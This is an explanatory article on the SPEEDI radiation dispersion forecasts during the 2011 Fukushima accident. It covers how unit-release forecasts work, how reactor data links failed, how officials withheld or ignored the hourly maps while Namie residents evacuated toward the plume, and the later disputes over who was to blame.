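# Why authorities ignored or misused automated forecasts during nuclear emergencies

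## How a radiation forecast is made and what it can tell an official

A dispersion forecast predicts where airborne radioactive material will travel, how concentrated it will be and where it will settle. Several governments run computer systems that produce these forecasts for nuclear accidents, so that officials can choose which towns to evacuate or keep indoors before the radioactive air arrives. The best-known test came in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The official Japanese system, SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information), produced a forecast every hour, but officials used none of them to make evacuation decisions. In other emergencies, officials made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on calculated figures. How avoidable either mistake was depends on what a forecast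 contains, and especially on how much of it is still useful when nobody knows how much material is escaping.

The becquerel (Bq) measures an amount of radioactive material by the number of atomic decays per second. Engineers give a release in becquerels per hour and the contamination of air in becquerels per cubic metre. To express harm to a person, they use the sievert, which measures radiation dose weighted by its effect on the body. Monitoring posts measure the dose rate in microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) per hour, or µSv/h, and normally show roughly 0.05 to 0.1 outdoors. On the afternoon of 12 March 2011, a post 5.6 km from the Fukushima plant reached 1,590 µSv/h, according to Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Three nights later, a monitoring car about 20 km from the plant measured 330 µSv/h, which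 the Japanese government reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Response to the nuclear emergency*.

### From the reactor to a dose

Every forecast needs a source term, which describes what the reactor releases, how much, when, and from what height. Height matters because winds differ with altitude. The IAEA found that when a hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 building on 12 March, the wind came from the south below 1 km and from the west above it. Material that stayed below 1 km would drift north along the coast, while material thrown higher would go out to sea.

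The mixture of radioactive substances released also affects how much radiation remains afterwards. The 1,590 µSv/h reading probably came from a deliberate venting of Unit 1, which released a lot of noble gas (chemically inert gas that does not stick to the ground) and relatively little iodine and caesium. By 15 March the dose rate there had dropped to 30 µSv/h. A second post had a lower peak of 904 µSv/h, which Chino links to the explosion, but about 200 µSv/h remained on 15 March because more of the material had settled.

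In Japan, the Emergency Response Support System (ERSS) was meant to take data from a damaged reactor, predict how the accident would develop and send SPEEDI an estimate of the source term. At Fukushima the data links failed, so SPEEDI never received that estimate. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses RASCAL, a program that estimates a release from the condition of the plant and projects doses downwind. The National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs more detailed models for federal agencies and corrects them against field measurements. It produced more than 300 analyses and predictions during the Fukushima emergency, according to Gayle Sugiyama, one of its scientists.

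The next step is to forecast the weather, and Yamazawa's *Roles and Limitations of Atmospheric Dispersion Calculations* describes the standard method. The modeller feeds a national weather service's forecast, which covers thousands of kilometres, into a regional model that adds mountains, coastlines and the daily heating and cooling of land and sea. The regional model produces maps of wind, turbulence and rain. The calculation is relatively easy over several hundred kilometres, where highs, lows and fronts determine the wind. Over distances of less than about 100 km, which is where the towns around a damaged plant lie, the terrain bends the flow, and sea breezes and valley winds can change within a few hours.

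The model then moves the material. Wind carries it along (advection) and turbulence spreads it out. SPEEDI did this with a large number of simulated particles, which the program pushed along with the computed wind and then counted in each cell of a grid, 250 metres wide in a sample run that Misawa and Nagamori (2008), in *System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information Network System*, reproduced. An older and much simpler method, the Gaussian plume model, gives the concentration C at ground level in one line:

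C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Here Q is the release rate, u the wind speed, H the height of the release and y the sideways distance from the centre line of the plume. σy and σz are the plume's sideways and vertical spread, which grow with distance from the source. The formula holds only over flat ground in steady, uniform weather, and Yamazawa doubts that it suits Japanese plants, most of which stand on rugged coasts. It still shows that concentration is proportional to Q, so doubling the release rate doubles the concentration everywhere. It also shows that concentration drops steeply towards the plume's edge. At a sideways distance of three times σy, it is about one ninetieth of the value on the centre line. A small error in the plume's predicted path can therefore cause a very large error in the predicted dose for a particular village.

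Some of the material leaves the air on the way. In dry deposition, turbulence brings it down to soil, leaves and roofs, where it sticks. Gravity plays only a small part, contrary to what some commentators said after 2011. In wet deposition, rain washes the material out of the air, and the effect can be drastic. On the night of 14 March, a plume from Fukushima reached the Tokyo area and instruments at Tsukuba recorded 153 Bq per cubic metre, but no rain fell through it. The French nuclear safety institute IRSN (2016) contrasts this with rainfall during the same episode, which caused significant contamination on land.

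The last step converts concentrations into doses. A person receives radiation from the passing cloud, from inhaled material and from material on the ground. For the inhaled part, the modeller multiplies the concentration in the air by the breathing rate, the time spent in the plume and a dose coefficient for each radioactive substance. The doses appear on a map as contour lines, which an official can compare with a limit. NARAC's standard maps mark the areas where the projected dose exceeds 1 and 5 rem (10 and 50 millisieverts), the lower and upper ends of the American guideline for evacuating or sheltering people (Foster, Pobanz and colleagues, 2013, *NARAC Technical Plot Guide*). Someone outdoors in a constant 330 µSv/h would reach 10 millisieverts in about 30 hours.

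### Three protective actions and the time they need

The main protective actions in the first hours are sheltering, stable iodine and evacuation. Sheltering means staying indoors with doors and windows shut and the ventilation off. It reduces people's exposure to radiation from the cloud and the amount of radioactive material they inhale. *Practical Guidance Practicability of Early Protective Actions* (2011) advises ordering it just before the contaminated air arrives, if possible. Stable iodine fills the thyroid gland with harmless iodine, which limits how much radioactive iodine the gland takes up, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *PAG Manual Fact Sheet* (2016). It does not protect against caesium or against radiation from outside the body.

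Evacuation protects people from the plume if they leave before it arrives. It also protects them from contaminated ground, against which sheltering and iodine help little. An older EPA table that matches protective actions to routes of exposure lists evacuation and relocation, but not sheltering or iodine, against radiation from deposited material. A plume may pass in hours, but the material it deposits can irradiate a town for years. An official may therefore have good reason to keep people indoors while the plume passes and move them out afterward.

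Evacuation also does harm. A study of a nursing home in Minamisoma, evacuated because of the Fukushima accident, suggested that sudden moves raise the risk of death for older people, according to the *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*. Evacuating everyone in every direction from the plant is therefore a harmful way to avoid relying on a forecast. Moving people at the wrong hour can also put them on the road under the plume, where they have less protection than in their houses.

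The time available to act depends on the wind speed and the distance from the plant. A light wind of 1.6 metres per second covers 5.76 km in an hour, so a town 30 km downwind has about five hours from the moment of release, and a town 10 km downwind has about an hour and three quarters. In that time, someone has to run the forecast, send it, interpret it and decide what to do, and residents have to hear the order and act on it.

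Real winds are less steady. A monitoring car at the main gate of the Fukushima plant recorded wind speeds from 0.9 to 5.6 metres per second, and directions that included south, east and northwest, between 23:15 and 23:55 on 15 March 2011 (*Monitoring data by a monitoring car at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, 2011, by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant). At the highest of those speeds, a plume would travel 30 km in an hour and a half.

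Measurements alone cannot warn people about a radioactive cloud before they breathe it in. The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) states that monitoring data are the most reliable values available but give no information about the future.

### Forecasting when nobody knows the release

A modeller who has no source term can still run the calculation by assuming a release of 1 becquerel per hour, a placeholder far smaller than the release in any reactor accident. This works because the radioactive material is too dilute to affect the wind, so the dose at each place is proportional to the release rate. A unit-release forecast maps the dose per unit of release rate, which depends on the weather, the terrain, the substance and the height of release.

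The numbers on such a map show the direction in which the material will spread and its relative concentration from place to place, according to the Government of Japan's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter from the interim report of the cabinet-appointed inquiry. They are so small that anyone who read them as real doses would conclude that nobody was in danger. The sample that Misawa and Nagamori printed has contours from 10⁻¹⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁸ millisieverts. A SPEEDI map for 21 March 2011 that reached the American regulator, the NRC (2011), has contours between 5×10⁻¹⁴ and 5×10⁻¹⁶ micrograys per hour (for this kind of radiation a gray is close to a sievert).

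One measurement can turn such a map into doses. Suppose the forecast gives 2×10⁻¹⁵ µSv/h at town A and 1×10⁻¹⁶ µSv/h at town B for each becquerel per hour released, and a monitor at A reads 200 µSv/h. Dividing 200 by 2×10⁻¹⁵ gives a release of 10¹⁷ Bq/h, and multiplying that by the factor for B gives 10 µSv/h there. The map puts A at 20 times the level of B, so an official can get the same answer by dividing 200 by 20, without knowing the release rate.

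| Release rate assumed (invented example) | Dose rate at A | Dose rate at B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Bq/h | 2×10⁻¹⁵ µSv/h | 1×10⁻¹⁶ µSv/h | 20 |
| 10¹⁴ Bq/h | 0.2 µSv/h | 0.01 µSv/h | 20 |
| 10¹⁷ Bq/h | 200 µSv/h | 10 µSv/h | 20 |

The release differs by a factor of a thousand between the last two rows, and so does every dose. At A, the dose rises from slightly above normal background to a level that calls for action. The direction of the plume and the ratio between the two towns' doses stay the same. An official who has only the map can tell that A is in more danger than B and which way people should not go, but not whether anyone needs to leave.

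NARAC's procedure, as Foster and colleagues describe it, follows the same logic. If the material is unknown, its staff plot a unit release, colour the contours grey to show that no health guideline applies to them, and suggest using the map to plan where to measure. Once a few field readings come in, they scale the source to fit, and they repeat this as more arrive.

The scaling above assumes a steady release and correct wind data. If a second explosion multiplies the release by ten, the dose rate at B will climb to 100 µSv/h when that air arrives, and officials could not have predicted this from the earlier reading at A. An error in the wind is worse because it makes both the ratio and the inferred release wrong. Suppose the plume passes directly over the town at B and only brushes A, where the monitor reads 2 µSv/h. Scaling then gives a release of 10¹⁵ Bq/h and a dose rate at B of 0.1 µSv/h,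 which would falsely reassure officials.

Rain over only one of the two towns also invalidates the ratio, since it leaves extra material on the ground there. These problems can occur together. Katata and colleagues (2015) attribute the worst contamination around Fukushima to the interaction of rainfall, plume movement and a changing release rate. A monitor also cannot distinguish between radiation from the cloud overhead and radiation from the ground. An official who mistook a reading of 200 µSv/h from old deposits for a live plume would conclude that the release was continuing after it had stopped. Finally, the method needs a working monitor in the right place, and the earthquake and tsunami had disabled 23 of Fukushima prefecture's 24 monitoring posts.

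### The kinds of error in a forecast

Errors in the source term are the largest. Yamazawa concludes from Fukushima that predicting a release rate in advance is difficult. Working backwards from environmental measurements usually gives an estimate accurate to within about a factor of three, but only after the material has been released. Such errors reduce a map's usefulness comparatively little, because an error in the total amount changes all the doses by the same factor.

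Errors in the predicted wind put the plume in the wrong place or give the wrong arrival time. For the SPEEDI runs of March 2011, Yamazawa puts the uncertainty at about 45 degrees in direction and a few hours in timing. At 30 km from the plant, 45 degrees corresponds to an arc of nearly 24 km. A forecast this uncertain can support a warning to everyone northwest of the plant, but not a decision to tell one village to stay and its neighbour to go. In nearly still air, even the predicted direction may be worthless. On the mornings of 12 and 13 March, dose rates rose slightly on various sides of the plant, and SPEEDI could not properly predict these rises.

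Models differ most in their predictions of rain and deposition. Yamazawa reports that properly run models produce much the same winds over distances of 20 km or more, but differ in where they predict rain and how they treat its washing of material out of the air, so their deposition maps differ significantly.

Together, these errors make a forecast much more reliable for the overall pattern than for the value at any one place. When researchers checked WSPEEDI-II, the long-range version of SPEEDI, against deposits from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the calculated value was within a factor of five of the measured one at about 65% of the locations. *Predictability of the dispersion of Fukushima-derived radionuclides* (Mészáros, Leelőssy and colleagues, 2016) compared a global model with data from 182 monitoring stations and found that it typically predicted peak concentrations to within a factor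 of ten. Yamazawa advises following the overall pattern and how it changes over time, and not relying on the value at any single spot.

Chino observes that daily totals are also more reliable than hourly snapshots, because a plume that arrives two hours later than forecast makes the snapshot wrong but barely changes the total. Officials can therefore use daily totals to decide which districts to prepare, but they have to rely on the less dependable hourly maps to decide when to send people indoors. Forecasters can show some of the uncertainty by running an ensemble of many forecasts with different plausible inputs.

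### Relying on a forecast too much or too little

An automated adviser is any system, from a dispersion model to a language model, whose output informs a decision that a person takes. Under-reliance is acting on the output less than its reliability warrants, and over-reliance is acting on it more than that. Users have to judge reliability separately for each part of the output, since a unit-release map may be a fair guide to direction while its dose figures mean nothing. In the invented example, an official who discards the map because nobody believes in a release of 1 Bq/h is under-relying on it, and loses the direction of the plume and the ratio between the towns. An official who moves families from A to B because of the computed 10 µSv/h, without asking whether it is raining in B or whether the reactor has begun to release more, is over-relying on it.

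## What happened to the forecasts at Fukushima, March to May 2011

In March 2011 the officials who handled the Fukushima accident had little to rely on except unit-release forecasts, because the data from which they could have estimated a source term never left the plant. Most of the written record of what they did with those forecasts comes from the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Japanese cabinet set up in May 2011. The committee had interviewed 456 people by the middle of December, according to its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). Some of the rest comes from emails that the American regulator released, newspaper interviews and a ministry's review of its own conduct, and these sources conflict in places.

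SPEEDI belonged to the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), which press reports usually call the science ministry. The Nuclear Safety Technology Center, a body under the ministry, ran the computer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the power plants, was in charge of ERSS, the reactor data system. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a panel of experts, advised the government.

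Under the national emergency manual, NISA had to get a source term from ERSS and pass it to MEXT. MEXT then had to run SPEEDI and send the results to NISA, the NSC, the prefecture and a local headquarters near the plant, where officials would use them to discuss protective actions. A 2008 national drill in Fukushima prefecture included all these steps, according to the Government of Japan's interim report.

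### How the reactor data failed to arrive

The inquiry's final report, which the Government of Japan published in July 2012, traces the failure through each part of the system. A server at Fukushima Daiichi collected the reactor readings. Its building had its own gas-turbine generator and kept its power. From there the readings went to a relay in the government safety inspectors' room in the plant's training building. A dedicated government line then carried them through the local headquarters to the ERSS computer.

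The relay stopped at 14:47 on 11 March, before the tsunami reached the plant. It normally ran on electricity from Unit 1, which shut down in the earthquake, and the two outside lines that should have taken over also failed. The training building had no emergency generator.

A battery unit should have kept it running for a while. But when TEPCO installed the relay in November 2010, its workers made a mistake about the location, and the supply cable was too short to reach the battery. They left the two unconnected, and nobody connected them in the four months before the earthquake. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government technical body, knew the battery was unconnected but did not check whether TEPCO had fixed the problem.

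The relay was in that room because TEPCO had tried to make the system more reliable. The company had once sent the data from all its plants through its head office. After a fire at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, it connected each plant directly, so that a fault at head office could not cut off every plant at once.

The government line also failed, at 16:43 according to the inquiry's text or 16:34 according to its diagram, so none of this decided the outcome. The data system at Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant about 12 km to the south, survived the earthquake and kept transmitting, but the same line failure stopped its readings from getting through.

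The battery could run for about two hours. If someone had connected it, the data would have flowed until about when the line failed, a few minutes before SPEEDI went into emergency mode. The inquiry concluded that a generator in the training building would not have kept the link working either.

### The hourly forecasts and who received them

At 16:40 on 11 March, MEXT ordered the Technology Center to switch SPEEDI to emergency mode, and the Center did so at 16:49. Its staff had no source term, so they followed an NSC guideline on radiation monitoring and began to calculate a unit-release forecast every hour, starting with the weather data for 16:00. The guideline's subject may help explain why the only office that used the forecasts was one that planned measurements.

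The table below follows the Government of Japan's interim report, except for the deleted email. *The Prometheus Trap / Men in Protective Clothing-2*, by Maeda in the national newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reported that deletion.

| Recipient | How the hourly forecasts arrived | What the recipient did with them |
|---|---|---|
| MEXT, NISA, the NSC and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency | From the Technology Center, from 11 March | Took no practical measures |
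| Local headquarters, about 5 km from the plant | Data link down; copies by fax over a satellite telephone | Took no practical measures |
| Fukushima prefectural office | Data link down and terminal out of reach in a damaged building; by email from the night of 12 March | Took no practical measures; someone later deleted the email |
| The prefecture's monitoring centre | Terminal down; a single email at about 23:00 on 11 March | Used it to plan measurements from 12 March |
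| Prime Minister's Office | Not on the distribution list | – |
| Namie and the other towns | Not on the distribution list | – |

The broken links only partly explain why officials did not use the forecasts, since the four bodies in the first row had them from the first evening and the prefecture had them a day later. The inquiry found that officials set the forecasts aside because a calculation from an assumed release rate of 1 Bq/h did not show anyone's actual dose. They also did not think to publish the results.

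### The special runs

Officials also ordered runs using release figures they had assumed. NISA ordered 45 between 11 and 15 March, MEXT ordered 38 between 12 and 16 March, and the NSC ordered one on the night of 12 March. NISA shared its results among the teams in its emergency centre. MEXT kept its results within its operations room, except for some that it gave to NISA and the NSC. The NSC considered its result fit only for internal discussion, so it showed it only to its members, its technical advisers and some of its staff.

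One of NISA's first runs came closest to reaching the people deciding on evacuation. It dealt with Unit 1, where pressure was rising and the government wanted TEPCO to vent the containment. NISA had the result shortly after 01:30 on 12 March and sent it to its staff at the Prime Minister's Office. They gave it to Cabinet Secretariat officials, who tried to share it with the ministry staff stationed in the basement.

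NISA had attached a warning that the forecast had low reliability because it was based on an assumed release. The Secretariat officials treated the forecast as reference material, and neither they nor NISA told the prime minister, Naoto Kan, about it. About four hours later, at 05:44, the government extended the evacuation zone from 3 km to 10 km, after ministers had discussed the change on the fifth floor of the same building.

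The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found no evidence that anyone from MEXT, the ministry that owned SPEEDI, was present where ministers decided on the evacuation zones. It also found that the ministers never considered using SPEEDI in their planning.

The inquiry's earliest record of ministers being shown a forecast is from 15 March, and those ministers had no say over evacuation. Reporters at a MEXT press conference had pressed the ministry to release SPEEDI results, so officials briefed the minister, the vice-minister and the parliamentary secretary. They used runs from both SPEEDI and its long-range version, not one of the hourly maps. These runs assumed that 10¹⁸ Bq of iodine and 10¹⁹ Bq of noble gas had all escaped at once.

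The maps showed highly radioactive clouds moving over Tohoku, the region the earthquake had just devastated. No such clouds existed, and anyone publishing the maps would have had to explain at length where they came from. The meeting ended without deciding whether to publish them.

### Namie, Tsushima and Nihonmatsu

Namie stretches from the coast just north of the plant far into the hills to the northwest. When the government ordered people within 10 km of the plant to evacuate on the morning of 12 March, town officials knew how far residents had to go but had no forecast to help them choose a direction. They moved the town hall's work to a branch office in Tsushima, a district about 30 km northwest of the plant. Buses took residents there and to three other districts 10 to 20 km from the plant. At 18:25 the government extended the evacuation zone to 20 km, and the people in those three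 districts had to move again.

*Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (Onishi and Fackler, 2011), a New York Times article, reports that the officials believed winter winds would carry any radioactive material south. It describes three nights in Tsushima when children played outside and some parents cooked rice with water from a mountain stream.

Kazushige Takahashi, who had fled there with his wife and son, gave a similar account in the Asahi Shimbun's *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*. About 80 people had packed into a community centre near where he was staying, and volunteers kept preparing food outdoors even after Unit 3 exploded on 14 March. He said most evacuees thought only about how far they were from the plant.

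Other people from Namie sheltered much closer to the reactors. Digges (2011), writing for the environmental group Bellona and drawing on Associated Press reporting, describes about 400 people at Karino Elementary School, 10 km from the plant. A forecast made before the planned venting had put the school directly in the path of the plume. The mayor said it took him more than a day to realise, from television, that they were in danger. He then sent buses that took some of them to another part of town where SPEEDI had also predicted the plume would go.

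Onishi and Fackler write that the wind had been blowing directly toward Tsushima and that SPEEDI had been showing this, but that was true for only some hours. The hourly forecasts that the Government of Japan reprinted show the plume moving west, and then northwest to north, on the afternoon of 12 March. They show it moving out to sea for nearly all of the following night, and inland to the west and northwest again from 13:00 on 15 March. The evacuees were under the predicted plume for only part of those three days, and nobody told them when they were.

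The statements they did hear were reassuring. On the evening of 12 March the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, said at a press conference that people outside the 20 km circle would not be affected. Maeda reports that TEPCO employees who came to the Tsushima branch office on 12 and 13 March wore no protective clothing and did not call the area dangerous. The police on traffic duty did wear it, and the chairman of the town assembly asked them to take it off because it frightened people.

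At 09:00 on 12 March, more than six hours before the explosion at Unit 1, prefectural teams measured 15 µSv/h in one district of Namie and 14 in another, more than a hundred times the normal level. Staff at the local headquarters faxed the data from the monitoring cars to NISA's emergency centre that day. NISA published the figures on 3 June, among a mass of other data, and the head of Namie's disaster headquarters first saw them in late August.

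On 14 March the mayor, Tamotsu Baba, learned from television that Unit 3 had exploded. He decided to move everyone to Nihonmatsu, a city further west, and the evacuation began on 15 March. The inquiry's interim report says that the route overlapped with the spread of radioactive material, and that many people took it unknowingly because nobody had published the SPEEDI results. According to the final report, only those who left at around 15:00 on 15 March were likely to have travelled in the same direction as the plume. The inquiry did not establish how many people that was.

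Many residents of Minamisoma, the next city up the coast, took a similar route. The road south ran close to the plant, and they assumed the earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the road north, so they drove inland through Iitate and Kawamata. One couple interviewed by the Asahi Shimbun went to a relative's house in Iitate on 14 March because they thought it was the safest place, and they saw snow fall there that evening.

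After hearing from an old colleague that radiation readings in Iitate were very high, a former employee of the village office suggested evacuating at once. The office refused because the readings were not official data.

### The reading of 330 µSv/h

On the evening of 15 March, a MEXT monitoring car measured 330 µSv/h in the Kawafusa district of Namie. The prefecture's monitoring centre had been using a SPEEDI forecast to plan measurements since 12 March, and the hourly forecasts for the evening of the 15th pointed west to northwest, the direction the car took. It is unclear from the inquiry's account whether anyone used a forecast to choose the spot. Either way, the state had by then used SPEEDI to decide where to take measurements, but not to advise the people living there.

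MEXT published the reading on 16 March under the wrong district name, Hirusone, and did not correct the error until February 2012. When reporters asked what 330 µSv/h meant for residents, MEXT officials replied that evaluating the figures was now the NSC's job. The NSC published no evaluations until 25 March.

On 29 March the NSC estimated that someone who had spent the previous two weeks outdoors in the worst-affected areas more than 30 km from the plant, in Namie and Iitate, might have received about 28 millisieverts. That was nearly three times the level at which Japanese guidelines called for people to stay indoors. NISA asked officials in the two municipalities to tell residents of those areas to stay inside as much as possible only after this estimate.

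### SPEEDI maps in Washington

While the people of Namie were spending their first night in Nihonmatsu, the Technology Center was emailing its maps to Americans. The evidence is in a batch of released emails that opens with Shea's *Let's add More Names to the RST Watch Standers List* (2011), a message about staffing at the NRC, the American regulator. The Center sent out its forecast for 01:00 at 01:33 on 16 March, Tokyo time. The US embassy in Tokyo forwarded five map files 26 minutes later, at 12:59 on 15 March, Washington time. The NRC's operations centre passed them on to its response teams at 13:10, 37 minutes after the Center sent out the forecast.

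By the following weekend, the embassy was routinely forwarding the forecasts. Hinds's *21MAR 0031 Speedi Data* (2011), an email from an assistant to the ambassador, is one of a series that forwarded the forecast for every hour from midnight to 04:00 on 21 March. Recipients further along the chain included the Department of Energy's emergency office, the NRC and the American forecasting centre NARAC. A full set contained a wind map, and maps of concentration and dose for each of the next three hours.

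The system was sometimes slow. The Department of Energy forwarded one forecast nearly 14 hours after the embassy had, with a note that it was "old data". The emails show that a foreign government was receiving hourly SPEEDI maps at least a week before any SPEEDI result appeared in Japan. They do not show whether anyone in Washington used the maps or on what day the Center first sent them.

Japanese agencies also did not pass on radiation data they received from the United States. The US Department of Energy measured radiation from the air between 17 and 20 March, and NISA and MEXT received the results through Japan's foreign ministry. According to a newspaper report, *Government ignored U.S. radiation monitoring data in days after 3/11*, these were measurements over a radius of about 45 km, not predictions. They showed high radiation in a band to the northwest, across Namie and Iitate.

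According to the Government of Japan's final report, NISA's international office received American data on 18 and 20 March. The inquiry could not determine whether the agency's leaders or the team responsible for residents' safety saw the data, partly because memories were vague. The NSC, whose task was to evaluate radiation data, was not among the first recipients. MEXT noticed this on 21 March and asked the foreign ministry to send the NSC a copy. The data contained no assumed release rate, so doubts about such a rate cannot explain the delay.

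### The meeting of 16 March

The 330 µSv/h reading had worried MEXT officials. They saw that someone would have to explain how dangerous the level was and whether people should leave, but they thought they could not judge this without data from the plant. Overnight the vice-minister, Kan Suzuki, consulted the deputy chief cabinet secretary, Tetsuro Fukuyama, and they arranged a meeting for about 08:00 on 16 March at the Prime Minister's Office. Edano chaired it, and officials from MEXT, NISA and the NSC attended.

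At the meeting, Edano divided responsibility for monitoring data collected on land more than 20 km from the plant. MEXT would compile and publish the measurements, the NSC would evaluate them, and the government's emergency headquarters would act on the evaluation. Nobody mentioned SPEEDI or said whether evaluating the measurements included running and publishing forecasts.

A few hours later, Suzuki told MEXT's other political leaders that because the NSC was now responsible for evaluation, it should also run SPEEDI and publish the results. They agreed. MEXT informed the NSC orally and sent over the two Technology Center operators who had been working in MEXT's operations room.

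After this message, MEXT thought that it had handed SPEEDI over to the NSC, but the NSC's staff believed only that they could now order calculations without asking MEXT first. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations lists this confusion among the reasons publication took so long.

### From the first publication to the last

On 17 March the NSC and specialists from two other institutes began estimating the missing source term by scaling unit-release forecasts to fit measurements. At about 09:00 on 23 March it had a map of the thyroid doses infants would have accumulated between 11 and 24 March. On the map, doses in areas northwest and south of the plant, outside the evacuation zone, exceeded 100 millisieverts, the level at which Japanese guidelines called for stable iodine.

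The NSC's chairman, Haruki Madarame, and a fellow commissioner took the result to the Prime Minister's Office. The NSC warned that the map assumed a child who stayed outdoors 24 hours a day and used data from only three places, one of them in a neighbouring prefecture. At a meeting under Kan, officials decided not to widen the evacuation zone for the time being and to have children's thyroids measured first. The NSC showed the map to the press at about 21:00, on instructions from the office.

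Survey teams then examined children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate between 26 and 30 March. None had a reading above the NSC's screening level of 0.2 µSv/h, which corresponds to a thyroid dose of 100 millisieverts.

The first SPEEDI result that the Japanese public saw, twelve days after the accident began, was a reconstruction of past doses. The hourly forecasts stayed unpublished. In April the government used SPEEDI in a similar way to help decide which places more than 20 km from the plant to evacuate. It looked for areas where people might receive 20 millisieverts in a year, basing each estimate mostly on measurements and using SPEEDI to help fill in the days before measurements began. On 22 April it designated areas including Iitate and the rest of Namie for evacuation, and gave their residents about a month to leave.

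The hourly forecasts and the special runs became public only after a long discussion about disclosure. On 24 March, MEXT had a pending request under Japan's freedom of information law. From late March, MEXT, NISA and the NSC consulted Fukuyama and another senior official at the Prime Minister's Office, and by mid-April they had nearly agreed on how to answer such requests. They would hand over the hourly unit-release forecasts, along with any reconstructions the NSC judged reliable enough, but would withhold the special runs based on assumed releases on the grounds that these would confuse people.

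On 5 April, on Edano's instructions, the Japan Meteorological Agency published forecasts it had made for the IAEA assuming a total release of 1 Bq. Late in the month, newspapers reported that the government was still holding back SPEEDI results. When the three bodies brought Edano their plan on 25 April, he told them to release everything instead. Goshi Hosono, one of Kan's closest advisers, announced the decision at a press conference the same day. By 3 May all the results were on the agencies' websites, though the earliest were by then more than seven weeks old.

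Separately, on 20 May, a department chief from Fukushima prefecture went to Namie's temporary town hall in Nihonmatsu to explain that the prefecture had received forecasts in March. By then, members of the prefectural assembly had begun asking about them. Maeda reported that Baba, the town's mayor, recalled asking the official, "Isn't this murder?", and said that the official wept as he apologised.

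### What the officials said afterwards

In August 2011, Digges reported several of the competing accounts. Seiki Soramoto, a member of parliament and former nuclear engineer whom Kan had consulted during the crisis, said "it was the prime minister's office that hid the Speedi data". He thought the people there did not understand the maps, did not know what to tell the public and found it easier to say nothing.

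Hosono, by then the minister for the nuclear crisis, denied that politics had played any part. He said the early results were withheld because they were incomplete and inaccurate, and that he first saw SPEEDI data on 23 March, "and on that day, we made them public". He was not sure about the days before that. Kan had told parliament in June that he had known nothing about the information and so could not judge it, although he had led a nuclear drill the year before.

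The Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* reported on MEXT's July 2012 review of its own conduct. The ministry conceded that it should have considered briefing other parts of the government in the first days, but maintained that it had followed the disaster plan by ordering the forecasts and sending them to the relevant agencies. It said the government had no plan for handling forecasts that were not based on real release data.

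All of these people were defending themselves or accusing others, and the inquiry's findings partly support each of them. Soramoto was right that a forecast reached the Prime Minister's Office early on 12 March. But as far as the inquiry could trace, it went no further than Cabinet Secretariat officials, which fits Kan's statement that he knew nothing. Soramoto's charge is better supported for the weeks after 23 March, when senior people in the office took part in talks about what to disclose. The interim report did not settle how far the office had shaped the plan to withhold the special runs.

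Hosono's date matches the NSC's visit to the office and its press conference that evening. His claim to have published the data the same day is true only of the reconstruction. The forecasts came out almost six weeks later. MEXT's claim to have distributed the hourly forecasts is well documented, but it does not cover most of the special runs, which MEXT passed on only in part, or the failure of the ministry's own ministers to decide anything on 15 March.

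Madarame called the SPEEDI maps no better than "a mere weather report" because they lacked real release data. SPEEDI's own staff told the Associated Press that he had misunderstood what the system was for.

There is less evidence about motives. Onishi and Fackler wrote that bureaucrats had withheld the forecasts out of a habit of avoiding responsibility and criticism. They added that political leaders later played down the data, "apparently fearful" of having to enlarge the evacuation zone. The word "apparently" indicates that this second motive was the reporters' inference.

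The inquiry had apparent direct evidence of a different motive. Its interim report stated, based on one attendee's account, that someone at the MEXT briefing on 15 March had said that releasing the maps could cause unnecessary confusion. Other attendees then gave statements that effectively denied this, and the Government of Japan's final report deleted the remark. The same worry does appear in the mid-April plan as the reason for withholding the special runs.

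## The view that the forecasts were good enough to guide evacuation

The dispute over who withheld the SPEEDI forecasts would matter much less if nobody could have used them. The government inquiry concluded that officials could have used them. So did Masamichi Chino of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), who checked the forecasts against measurements, and a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan, in an opinion published in September 2023. The parliamentary inquiry and Japan's current nuclear regulator disagree.

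### Why direction might be enough

On this view, the forecasts could have guided an evacuation that was happening anyway. The government ordered everyone within 3 km, then 10 km, then 20 km to leave because of the state of the reactors, without estimating anyone's dose. The orders left open when each family should leave, by which road, and whether it should stay indoors for some hours first. Those decisions depend mainly on where the air from the plant will travel, which a unit-release forecast shows. The amount of radioactive material in that air matters much less, because a road outside the plume is safer than a road under it however much is released. Proponents therefore argue that officials discarded the forecasts for lack of a release estimate that these decisions did not require.

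*Wrap-up and Recommendations*, a chapter of the final report by the cabinet-appointed inquiry (ICANPS), concludes that local governments and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave if someone had sent them the unit-release forecasts. Every alternative it lists concerns the hour of departure or the route. Deciding whether a zone should be larger or smaller requires a dose estimate as well as a direction, so the zones might well have been the same.

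ICANPS blames the failure on a preconception, held by many of the officials responsible, that SPEEDI had no role in evacuation once the reactor data stopped. The monitoring guideline described what to do without a source term, but the agencies had never agreed whether that passage applied to evacuation.

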